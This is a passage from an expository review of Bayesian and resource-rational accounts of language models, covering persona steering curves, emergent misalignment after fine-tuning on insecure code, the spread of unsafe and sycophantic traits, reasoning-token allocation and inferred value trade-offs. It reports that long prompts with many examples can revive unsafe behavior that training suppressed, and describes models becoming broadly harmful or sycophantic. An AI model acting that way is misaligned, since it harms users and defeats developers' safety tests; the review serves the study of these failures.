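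The held-out predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on average, and the predicted switch points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. The corresponding correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98. The correlation was 0.96 on a task with no persona, in which Llama had to learn swapped labels for the mood of financial news, but only 0.87 for traits that the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

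The switch points are the stricter test because the models often reached probabilities near 100% after relatively few examples, and any curve that levels off at the top will match those long flat stretches. The held-out steering strengths mostly lay between strengths used in the fit, and every fit included the full range of prompt lengths. The results therefore show that the formula can fill in missing steering strengths, but not that it can forecast behavior on long prompts after being fitted to short ones. The researchers also fitted each combination of persona and model separately, so the results don't show that the parameters can be reused for another persona or model.

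The discount on evidence may not carry over to other tasks either. Gupta and colleagues fitted a forgetting rate to coin flips for Llama 3.1 8B, and that rate limits the total evidence to about eight flips' worth, whereas N^(1−α) keeps growing as N increases.

### Where it breaks down

Under strong steering, the probability of a fitting answer moved back towards 50%, even in very long prompts, whereas the formula predicts that it should approach 0% or 100%. Bigelow and colleagues tested 33 steering strengths but fitted only 29, and focused on the range in which behavior changed steadily. The formula probably fails under strong steering because a large vector pushes the activations outside their normal range, where position along the steering direction no longer tracks the persona. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the same tradeoff, in which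 steering must be strong enough to overcome the model's prior but weak enough to keep the activations within their normal range. The right strength may also differ from prompt to prompt.

Steering had no clear effect in phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model might not represent the personas as directions, that their method of making vectors might have failed, or that the model might not represent the concept. The last explanation fits some evidence from other experiments in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which reports that the most common kind of failure occurs when a prompt's activations point away from the steering direction, a sign that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt. But this explanation is useful only if researchers can tell in advance when it applies.

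The formula's derivation suggests one possible check of this kind. In theory, *a* equals the squared length of the concept's vector, so steering should work better when activations for answers that fit the concept lie further from activations for answers that don't. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested this idea on 50 behaviors and found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering success. Bigelow and colleagues fit *a* to behavior instead of calculating it from the vector's length, since their vectors only approximate the true directions. They also chose the layer to steer by trial, because steering usually worked in just one layer or a few.

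The formula also fits averages over many prompts better than the model's response to any single prompt. Suppose that half of all prompts start from log odds of −4 and the other half from −8, with the other parameters as in the example. At 36 examples, the fitting answer has a probability of 88% in the first half and 12% in the second. The average is 50%, as the formula predicts with b = −6, but no single prompt gives 50%. Bigelow and colleagues compare this to findings that groups of people can come close to optimal answers when individuals don't. The comparison is reasonable if the variation between prompts is noise. But if some wordings consistently start closer to the switch point, the average hides a difference between prompts that a developer would want to know about.

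### Comparing the Bayesian curve with its rivals

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, had already derived a curve for the effect of examples from Bayes' rule, without steering, and compared it with curves that have no Bayesian origin. In its simplest form, the model expects answers of the demonstrated kind with probability P+ if the demonstrated task is the right one and P− if it is not. Its forecast is the posterior predictive. The log posterior odds of the demonstrated task after n examples are

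ln(prior odds) + K × n × ln(P+/P−)

where K is a fitted number for how efficiently the model uses each example.

This evidence grows linearly with the number of examples, while Bigelow's grows ever more slowly, and the difference matters when training lowers the prior. If K = 1, P+ = 0.9 and P− = 0.3, each example adds 1.1 to the log odds. The demonstrated task then becomes the more probable one after just over four examples if its prior is 1%, and after just over eight if its prior is 0.01%. In Bigelow's formula with γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the same reduction in the prior raises the number of examples needed from 21 to 85. Two Bayesian models can therefore predict very different amounts of protection from the same reduction in the prior.

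Arora and colleagues first trained small networks on the artificial text that Xie and colleagues had designed. When they fitted each curve to all the data, a logistic curve came out slightly ahead and the Bayesian curve slightly behind, with errors between 2.7% and 2.8% of the average probability. When they fitted only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian curve did best:

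| Curve | Error on the remaining 95% |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | 4.9% |
| Power law | 6.2% |
| Logistic | 8.1% |
| Bounded power law | 11.4% |

The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal across the five sources of text, which matches how often the researchers sampled each source. This match is a good reason to treat the parameter as a prior in these networks. A good fit alone would be weaker evidence, because a curve can fit well without its parameters matching anything in the world.

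The advantage did not carry over to real models. Across seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average errors of the four curves ranged from 16.0% to 16.8%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian reading is compatible with the models' behavior, but don't claim to have shown that the models are Bayesian. The real-model comparison used the whole curve, which other S-shaped curves can fit just as well, so it did not test extrapolation, where the Bayesian curve had succeeded.

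They also used the curve to study what fine-tuning changes. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted prior on unsafe behavior was lower than in the original model, but the posterior still rose close to its maximum when the prompt contained enough examples. On this reading, instruction tuning made the behavior less likely at the start but did not remove the model's ability to learn it from a prompt. Experiments on the small networks suggest that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the training method. Modest fine-tuning on one source mainly changed the prior. Training the networks to prefer one source's text over the others' also changed the probabilities they gave to typical text from every source, and all four curves fit less well.

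### Fine-tuning as evidence about a character

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic extend the same idea to all of an assistant's training. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. In their formal Bayesian version, pretraining supplies a prior over characters the Assistant might be, and each training example raises the weight of characters who would have given that response. The prompt then updates the resulting posterior.

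The theory is meant to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, becomes harmful in unrelated conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that a malicious programmer is 20 times as likely as a helpful one to add a security flaw that nobody requested. Each such example adds ln 20, or about 3.0, to the log odds that the Assistant is malicious. If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for teaching, both programmers are equally likely to write it, so the example adds nothing. Consistent with this, fine-tuning on insecure code does not produce broad misalignment when the training prompts explicitly request such code.

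Experiments on activations support part of this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of directions that exist before the harmful fine-tuning. When the researchers removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment, which increased as they were added more strongly. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects also increased broad misalignment. A Bayesian would expect this, because faults in many subjects are stronger evidence of a general character than faults in one, which might reflect a narrow weakness.

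But fine-tuning seems to do more than choose among existing characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models play 100 different personas while answering a moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Repeated answers by the same persona also became less consistent, although fine-tuning on secure code also caused much of this loss. If fine-tuning on insecure code had only changed the Assistant's default character, the model should still have played the other characters as well as before. In Bayesian terms, fine-tuning appears to have damaged the hypotheses as well as changed their weights.

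Marks and colleagues do not claim their theory is complete, and they consider the strict view, that fine-tuning only updates the weights of existing hypotheses, somewhat too strong. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's unfinished message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model usually favors and one it usually avoids. The model completed the message with the outcome for the favored task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many such messages, the pretrained version usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's character should not affect a coin flipped by the user, so fine-tuning had changed something beyond the model's expectations about the Assistant.

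The theory has no measured priors or likelihoods, which makes it hard to refute. Marks and colleagues attribute mistakes that no human character would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the model simulating the character badly. They may be right, but a theory that can attribute any failure to either the character or the simulation needs an independent way to tell which is responsible. The theory also does not predict how coherent a newly induced persona will be, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out.

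### A regularity with no rational explanation

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, predicted how far a trained trait spreads without assuming that a model infers anything. They fine-tuned five open models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the trait appeared there and in other subjects. They then converted each rate with the probit function, which gives the position on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. A rate of 50% becomes 0, for example, and 84% becomes about 1. On this scale the rates in two subjects lie close to a straight line:

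probit(rate in the new subject) ≈ intercept + slope × probit(rate in the training subject)

With an intercept of −1 and a slope of 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 16% of questions in the other subject. If it gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, the rate in the other subject would be about 34%.

For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison, a single line explained at least 90% of the variance across all five models. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. When the researchers predicted each model's rates from the other four, the predictions explained a median of 94% of the variance for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe answers. There were exceptions, such as OLMo-3-7B, which had a slope of only 0.16 for medical questions when trained on unsafe sports advice,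 while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66.

For unsafe answers, the slope also depended on which layers the researchers trained. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Sycophancy spread almost completely in both cases. Steering, by contrast, produced the most unsafe answers at middle layers, and its slope showed no consistent trend with depth. Mukherjee and colleagues do not settle on an explanation for this difference.

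### What the rational reading adds

Mukherjee's line successfully predicted a model that was not used to fit it, a test that Bigelow and colleagues did not run on their formula. Bigelow's formula is also mathematically an ordinary logistic regression on steering strength and a power of the number of examples, so a statistician could have fitted it without mentioning priors or evidence. The Bayesian interpretation gives a reason to expect the effects of prompts and steering to add on the log-odds scale, but the linear effect of steering comes from the linear representation hypothesis, and the power term comes from earlier measurements of how models learn.

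A more distinctive Bayesian claim is that an example's effect should depend on how much better one hypothesis predicts it than the other. Under Bigelow's assumptions, 20 answers that fit the persona and 20 that contradict it should cancel out, returning the log odds to b. Questions that people with and without the persona would answer the same way should have no effect, however many the prompt contains. The experiments tested neither prediction because they used only examples that fit the persona.

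Training a model on the same insecure code leads to different behavior depending on whether the user in the training data asked for it. Mukherjee's line cannot predict this difference, because it requires the trait's measured rate in the training subject as input. A theory of what the training data imply about a character can predict it, although Marks and colleagues applied theirs to results that were already known.

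The effect of training different layers is harder to explain with a Bayesian account of fine-tuning. The training examples provide the same evidence about the Assistant's character whichever layers the researchers update. But once a model has learned the unsafe behavior well, training the later layers spreads it less to other subjects than training the early ones, even when the behavior is equally frequent in the original subject. To explain this, the account would need a description of where the network stores its hypotheses and how training changes them.

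### Why sudden shifts matter for safety

In the worked example, the unwanted behavior would appear less than 2% of the time in a safety test with at most four examples in the prompt, but 88% of the time with 64 examples. Developers therefore cannot assume that behavior that is rare in short tests will stay rare in long conversations. Near the switch point, a little extra steering can also have a large effect. The formula implies that lowering the prior, through training or moderate steering, delays the switch but does not prevent it. In Arora's results for Llama, too, enough examples could revive behavior that training had suppressed.

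The log odds change much more gradually than the probability. In the same example, they rise from −6 to −4 to −2 as the prompt grows from 0 to 4 to 16 examples, while the behavior is still uncommon. A developer with access to the model's token probabilities could use this rise as a warning. But the forecast would be rough, because the switch point is very sensitive to α. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 with b and γ fixed moves the switch point from 36 examples to 88.

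*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in toy transformers whose behavior is almost exactly Bayesian, the Bayesian description can also guide a search for behavior that testers specify in advance. The evidence for deployed assistants is weaker. A model's yes-or-no answers about what it would say do not establish what it would do as an agent with tools. Model size also matters, since Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. If even larger models switch as quickly, developers will have less opportunity to detect the change from shorter prompts.

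## Whether reasoning models spend computation rationally

The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues penalizes complexity only during training, so it doesn't penalize long answers. But reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and researchers can measure this computation in tokens. They can therefore ask whether a model balances expected utility against computation well each time it answers, though they need a standard for using tokens well to do so.

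### The best way to divide a budget

Suppose several problems share a fixed number of tokens, and each correct answer is worth the same. If the last token spent on one problem raised the chance of success more than the last token spent on another, moving a token to the more productive problem would increase the expected number of correct answers. At the best split no such move helps, so the last token buys the same gain on every problem that receives any:

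p₁′(t₁) = p₂′(t₂) = … = λ

Here pᵢ(tᵢ) is the chance of solving problem i with tᵢ tokens, and pᵢ′(tᵢ) is the rate at which that chance rises as tᵢ increases. Economists call λ the shadow price, which here is roughly the number of extra problems solved if the budget grew by one token.

Suppose a model has a budget of 5 units of computation, where a unit might be 1,000 tokens. Its chance of success after spending t units is 1 − e^(−t) on an easier problem and 1 − e^(−t/4) on a harder one, so the harder problem needs four times as much computation to reach the same chance of success.

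| Split | Units on easier problem | Units on harder problem | Chance of solving easier | Chance of solving harder | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2.1 | 2.9 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 1.39 |
| Equal | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.38 |
| In proportion to difficulty | 1 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.26 |

At the best split, extra computation raises the chance of success on each problem at a rate of about 0.12 per unit. When the split follows difficulty, the rate is 0.37 for the easier problem and 0.09 for the harder one, which means the harder problem gets far too much computation. Which problem should get more also depends on the total budget. Below about 3.7 units, the easier problem should get more, and below about 1.4, the harder one should get nothing. Spending more computation on harder problems is therefore not, by itself, evidence of resource rationality.

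Real success curves often have a different shape. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, found that short attempts at hard competition problems by Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost always failed. Accuracy rose sharply past a certain length, then leveled off. With such curves, an allocation can be poor even when the last unit of computation adds the same amount on every problem. Suppose two problems each need four units before they have any chance of success. An equal split of five units solves neither, and the last unit adds nothing on either problem, so the gains are equal. Giving all five units to one problem would be better because that problem might then be solved. A good allocator also has to drop a problem when its expected benefit doesn't justify all the tokens it needs.

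Wan and colleagues built an allocator that does this, using a small network to predict how many tokens each question requires. When tokens were scarce, its accuracy was up to three times that of an equal split. But the allocator is not part of the language model, so the result shows how much good allocation can help without showing that models allocate well on their own.

### Brute force and elimination

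Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) asked in *Are More Tokens Rational?* whether models become resource-rational without any reward for saving computation. They wrote 3,000 logic puzzles, each with 3 to 16 variables that were on or off in a series of trials. Two variables determined the outcome of every trial through a known rule, and the model had to find the pair. The rule might be AND (positive when both variables are on), XOR (positive when exactly one is on) or XNOR (the reverse of XOR).

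One can solve such a puzzle by brute force, checking each pair against the trials, or by elimination, going through the trials and crossing out every pair that contradicts them. Brute force requires remembering only one pair at a time, while elimination requires keeping track of all the remaining pairs. There are 6 possible pairs with four variables and 120 with 16.

The researchers tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a thinking version of Qwen3, and two related instruction-tuned models that also write out steps but did not have the same reinforcement learning. Another language model classified the strategy in each response, and matched human labels in 86 of 100 test cases. Both kinds of model mostly used brute force when there were few variables and shifted towards elimination as the number grew. With XOR and XNOR, the DeepSeek models shifted less and the Qwen models hardly at all.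 DeepSeek-R1 remained almost perfectly accurate on every rule, but the instruction-tuned models became less accurate on XOR and XNOR as the puzzles grew.

Hu and colleagues explain the XOR result by the effort of keeping a long list of pairs. Suppose 8 of 16 variables are on in a trial with a positive outcome. Under AND, both variables in the pair must be on, which leaves 28 pairs and rules out the eight variables that are off. Under XOR, one must be on and the other off, which leaves 64 pairs and rules out no single variable. This is a sensible but incomplete reason to prefer brute force. A negative outcome leaves 92 pairs under AND and only 56 under XOR, so an average XOR trial removes more pairs.

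Hu and colleagues conclude from these patterns that resource rationality emerges from longer reasoning itself. The models' strategies respond to the structure of the puzzle, but the experiment doesn't test the condition for allocating tokens well. The models had no shared token budget and no penalty per token, so a long answer to one puzzle didn't reduce the tokens available for another. Hu and colleagues also didn't measure how much additional reasoning raised the chance of success, or how many tokens each strategy would have used on the same puzzle. Responses grew longer with more variables and more trials, but they would also do so under the poor split in the table. DeepSeek-R1 had near-perfect accuracy, and it might have done just as well if it had stopped much earlier.

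The number of pairs and trials also explained little of the choice between strategies. The best statistical model had a pseudo-R² of 0.16, where 0 means no improvement over ignoring both. Hu and colleagues suggest that, alternatively, responses may be longer because the network has trouble keeping track of intermediate results unless it writes them down. If so, length reflects a limit on what the network can hold in its activations, and the network may not be weighing the benefits of a longer response against the extra computation at all.

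### Six problems, one budget

A stronger test makes several problems share one budget. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. Each set had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, graded by how many tokens three reference models normally spent on them. The budget for a set was 20% or 80% of what the tested model used on such a set without a limit. It was counted in tokens when the models worked without tools, and in actions when they could run commands and code.

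To find out what a better allocation could achieve, the researchers also ran each problem alone at several budget levels, five times per level. They then chose a level for each problem, possibly zero, to maximize the expected number of correct answers within the same total budget. They call this allocation, the best in hindsight, the oracle. The table shows the average number of correct answers, out of six, in mathematics without tools.

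| Model | Own result, 20% budget | Oracle, 20% budget | Own result, 80% budget | Oracle, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.34 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 5.08 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 3.54 | 3.70 | 4.32 | 5.06 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.32 | 3.08 | 2.72 | 3.72 |
| Hy-3 | 2.40 | 3.36 | 3.72 | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 2.52 | 2.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 4.30 | 4.18 | 4.96 |

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the oracle got as many answers right with the small budget as the model did with one four times as large. Without tools, the models averaged 1.16 fewer correct answers per set than the oracle across all three subjects. Of the 72 comparisons with and without tools, the oracle did better in 71 and tied in the other.

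Part of this shortfall comes from how the oracle works. It uses advance information about how each problem responds to computation, which no model has, and it also benefits from luck. If a problem has a true 50% chance of success at two budget levels and the researchers try each level five times, the higher of the two observed success rates will average 62%. However, the oracle is at a disadvantage in being counted as using the full budget level even when the model finished early. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the oracle as a measure of room for improvement, not as a policy that anyone could run.

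The effect of problem order is better evidence of poor allocation because it doesn't depend on the oracle. The researchers randomized the order, so on average the first problem warranted no more computation than the sixth. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budgets. With the small budget, the first problem took between 21% and 53% of the output, compared with an equal share of 17%. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the main cause of the lower accuracy. When two of the models saw all six problems but had to solve only one, their accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

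Some of the failure may come from models losing track of how much of their budget they have used. Without tools, a model receives its total budget but no running count of its use. With tools, it receives a count of the actions remaining, and the relative shortfall was smaller in 27 of 36 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the oracle in mathematics on the small budget. But tools also make problems easier to solve, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the running count.

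The researchers then required three of the models to take, on every problem, one step that counted against their budget before taking a second on any. All three improved in programming, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro going from 2.60 correct answers to 4.10, but two got worse in mathematics. To equalize the gains from its last tokens on each problem, a model must be able to estimate those gains. Wang and colleagues suggest that compiler errors and test results indicate whether more work on a program will help, while a brief look at a mathematics problem reveals less.

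### Gathering evidence and using it

A model can also divide its thinking badly within a single problem. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated choosing what evidence to collect from using that evidence. In the study's game, one of four buttons shows red on 90% of presses, and the other three do so on 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player names the biased button. On some rounds, up to three buttons are unavailable.

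If the first press shows red, the probability that the pressed button is the biased one rises from 25% to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5), or 37.5%. The best policy is to always press the available button most likely to be biased, then name the most likely button at the end. This policy succeeds in 67.8% of games.

The researchers also calculated how often a Bayesian would succeed with the evidence each player collected. Suppose a player succeeds in 55% of games and a Bayesian with the same evidence would succeed in 62%. The player loses 7 percentage points by using the evidence badly, and another 5.8 points by collecting worse evidence than the best policy would have.

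Guiomar and colleagues tested eight models at both low and high reasoning effort. High effort reduced the models' loss from using evidence by 10.9 points, or about four-fifths, but their loss from collecting it by only 3.0 points, or little more than a third. At high effort, the models lost an average of 2.9 points when using evidence and 5.1 when collecting it. People showed the opposite pattern, losing 5.8 points when using evidence and 1.5 when collecting it.

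At high effort, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on collecting evidence and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final choice, even though tokens helped more on average in the final choice. These averages don't show whether the model should move tokens to the final choice, because the optimality condition concerns the gain from the last token used, and the last thousand tokens on the final choice may already have improved nothing.

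Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a model that starts from the Bayesian posterior and allows four kinds of departure from it:

- Memory describes whether early or recent evidence counts too much.
- Strategy describes how closely presses and final choices follow the evidence.
- Choice bias covers a liking for particular buttons and a tendency to repeat the last press.
- Occlusion awareness describes how reliably a player avoids unavailable buttons.

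With more reasoning, models generally weighted the evidence in memory more evenly, and their final choices followed it more closely. Their strategy for pressing buttons changed less.

The fitted model predicted held-out choices better than a baseline based on how often each player chose each button. That baseline is easy to beat because it ignores the evidence in the game. In a more demanding check, losses in simulated games correlated with losses in real ones at 0.95 for using evidence and 0.75 for collecting it. The four kinds of parameter show where players fall short of the best policy, but none of them is a penalty for computation. The fit is therefore not evidence that the remaining errors save enough effort to be worth making.

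### Tokens and human thinking time

People also have to decide how long to think, and their response times can be compared with a model's reasoning without an oracle. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compares these times with the number of reasoning tokens that DeepSeek-R1 produced on the same problems. The published version covers seven types of problem. MIT News reported in *The cost of thinking* that arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while puzzles about transforming colored grids took the most of both.

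In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), Yueqing Hu and Tianhong Wang report that the correlation between tokens and response times averaged 0.57 within a type of problem and was 0.97 across types, though the second figure is based on only seven data points. Other researchers have found similar relationships in content moderation (*AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation*, 2025) and in abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for a set of facts (*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, 2026).

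These correlations show that people and models find many of the same problems demanding, but not that either uses the right amount of computation, since even a wasteful thinker may need more steps for a harder problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) reanalyzed the data by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the colored grids, successful attempts were about 27% longer than failed ones for people, but about 21% shorter for models. Some people gave up quickly, while models that failed tended to keep writing, with more expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "actually".

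It would be easy to read this as sensible people and wasteful models, but the outcome of an attempt is unknown while it is under way. On the resource-rational account, one should continue as long as

E[improvement in the answer from one more step] > cost of that step

The length of a failed attempt doesn't show whether the effort was rational, because a long attempt can be worth trying even if it fails, and a short one can be a mistake. Each model also attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between models that solved a puzzle and models that didn't. Wang proposes testing this directly by randomly assigning token budgets to repeated attempts by the same model at the same problem. If accuracy levels off while the reasoning keeps getting longer, the extra tokens are wasted.

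Hu and Wang ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on six types of problem at low, medium and high effort settings, rather than imposing exact budgets. Token counts hardly changed on arithmetic and changed only modestly elsewhere, and their correlation with human times across problem types stayed at about 0.89. They conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that the models learned in training how to distribute tokens among problems. If so, the models would be allocating tokens by a habit that was roughly right for the training problems, without calculating costs and benefits afresh. But gpt-oss-20b responded more strongly to the effort setting in Guiomar's game, so the conclusion may not extend to every task.

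### The model's cost, the developer's and the user's

All of these tests leave open what the tokens cost and who bears the cost. A network doesn't get tired or bored, so it has no obvious cost of its own beyond the limit on how much it can write. A price can enter through training if developers reward

(1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) − λ × number of tokens

When λ is zero, a model gains by continuing as long as there is any chance of improving the answer. In the worked example, both success curves rise forever, so without a token penalty the best policy would never stop. Long chains of thought can therefore be optimal when the reward counts only correct answers. When Filbry and colleagues had Gemma calculate exact posteriors, it repeatedly rechecked results it already had, which is wasteful only if λ is above zero.

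The developer does pay for computation, in training and in serving customers, and may penalize or cap the length of responses. Wang also points out that training may reward features of long responses regardless of whether they improve accuracy. A model could then keep writing after its answer has stopped improving, because training rewarded the writing itself.

Longer reasoning costs the user more money and makes them wait. OpenAI offers reasoning effort as a setting from none to max and charges for reasoning tokens as output, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for language models. In one test in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort. Suppose 1,000 tokens cost one cent. Another 1,000 tokens are worth buying only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 1 percentage point when that answer is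 worth $1, or by more than 0.01 points when it is worth $100. The question alone usually doesn't indicate how much a correct answer is worth to the user, so the same response may be too long for one user and too short for another.

The penalty per token is therefore a free parameter unless researchers fix it in advance or, as in R³-Bench, impose the budget themselves. Without an imposed budget, they can still test whether a single penalty fits all of a model's choices. In the split that followed difficulty, the last unit added 0.37 successes on the easier problem and 0.09 on the harder one, so no single penalty can justify both if the answers are worth the same. If the harder answer is worth four times as much, that split is optimal. The same allocation could therefore reflect either a poor use of computation or a preference for solving the harder problem.

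## Inferring goals and trade-offs from choices

Researchers can apply the rational method in reverse by starting from an agent's behavior and inferring the goals that would make it sensible. For example, they can ask whether a model used too many tokens on a hard problem or simply valued solving it. Economists call this approach revealed preference, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning, where the goals are expressed as rewards. In both cases, researchers must first assume how closely the agent's choices follow its goals.

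### The softmax choice rule

The usual assumption is that the agent picks better options more often but sometimes picks worse ones. The softmax rule expresses this as

P(option i) = exp(βU_i) / Σ exp(βU_j)

where U_i is the utility of option i, the sum runs over all the options, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best option. With two options, the log odds of choosing A over B are β(U_A − U_B).

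Suppose A has a utility of 3, B has a utility of 1, and β is 1. The log odds are 2, so the agent picks A 88% of the time. If the utilities double to 6 and 2 and β halves to 0.5, the log odds are still 2 and the agent still picks A 88% of the time. However many choices the researcher records, the researcher cannot tell from them whether the agent has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weaker ones and chooses carefully. The researcher can still infer the relative strength of the preferences. If the log odds of B over a third option C are 1, the gap in utility between A and B is twice the gap between B and C, whatever β is.

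Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, ran into this problem when they fitted choices between gambles. Their model included a loss-aversion parameter, which multiplies the utility of every loss. If both options are losses, multiplying their utilities has the same effect as raising β, so researchers cannot separate the two using the data. They therefore fitted one β for gains and another for losses.

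A language model uses a softmax to turn its scores, called logits, into next-token probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the gap between the logits of two one-token answers as a scaled utility difference. The researcher then doesn't have to ask the same question many times, but the scale is still unknown. The scale also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that divides the logits before the model picks a token. Halving the temperature would raise the 88% in the example to 98% without changing the model's weights.

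### Honesty, kindness and appearances

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the softmax rule to study how language models balance truth against kindness. It borrows a model of human polite speech from Yoon and colleagues (2020). In a typical question, someone asks how their cake tasted, and the prompt gives the real opinion of the person answering on a scale from one to five stars. The language model picks a reply from eight phrases, made up of four descriptions and their negations.

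The utility of a phrase is a weighted sum of three terms:

U = ω_inf × U_inf + ω_soc × U_soc + ω_pre × U_pre

The informational term is the logarithm of the probability that a listener assigns to the true rating after hearing the phrase. The social term is the average rating the listener would infer, since a higher rating is nicer to hear. The self-presentational term measures how well the phrase conveys the balance between kindness and informativeness that the speaker wants to project. This balance, φ, ranges from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative).

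The table uses made-up numbers for a one-star cake to show the trade-off between the first two terms, leaving out self-presentation. The last three columns give the utility of each phrase under different weights on information and kindness.

| Phrase | Chance listener infers one star | Average stars inferred | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
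| "Terrible" | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| "Not amazing" | 0.30 | 2.5 | −0.46 | 0.65 | 1.76 |
| "Good" | 0.02 | 4.0 | −2.33 | 0.04 | 2.42 |

A speaker who mostly wants to inform says "terrible", one who mostly wants to please says "good", and one who wants both equally says "not amazing". People asked to be both informative and kind did use more such indirect phrases to describe bad work. Murthy and colleagues started from the phrases that language models chose and inferred the weights, φ and rationality parameter that best accounted for them.

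Without instructions about goals, reasoning models projected a more informative balance than models that answered immediately. Their φ was higher by 0.23 at low reasoning effort and by 0.21 at medium effort. At low effort, the weight on informing the listener was also significantly higher for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but not for Google's. However, the reasoning and non-reasoning models were different releases, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so reasoning may not have caused these differences.

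Instructions shifted the weights in the expected directions, and by more than they do in people. In the human data, φ was 0.49 for speakers trying to inform and 0.37 for those trying to be kind. When language models were told to make someone feel good, φ fell sharply and the weight on self-presentation rose, while the weights on information and kindness were low. Murthy and colleagues had proposed this combination as a signature of sycophancy, or pleasing the user at the expense of the truth. They have not yet checked it on models deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

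In *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, a summary of the work, Murthy and Qian (2025) take these large shifts as a sign that prompts can easily make models give up some values for others. But a model whose only constant goal was to follow instructions would produce the same shifts. The fitted weights describe what the model's answers favored under one prompt, and its answers may favor something else under another.

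### How the weights change in training

Murthy and colleagues also tracked the weights while training two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model with every combination of two feedback datasets and two training methods, DPO and PPO, for eight runs in all. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training.

Models trained on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that rewards truthfulness and following instructions, ended up with more weight on information than those trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments that emphasizes harmlessness. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data. Qwen kept a higher weight on information and a lower one on self-presentation than Llama did, with every combination of feedback data and training method. The method mostly made little difference, but PPO brought φ to about 0.7 in all four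 of its runs, while DPO brought Qwen's close to 1.

Developers may therefore find it hard to change a model's trade-offs late in training by choosing different feedback. The experiment probably exaggerates this difficulty, though. Both starting models had already been through instruction tuning, so their lasting differences may not come from pretraining. Each run made only one pass through the feedback data, and the reward model for PPO had learned partly from the same two data sets.

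### What the weights measure

The fitted parameters predicted held-out answers with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. An error of 0.03 means that the predicted probability of a phrase was typically off by about 17 percentage points. Random parameters are an easy baseline to beat, and the comparison did not include a different kind of model.

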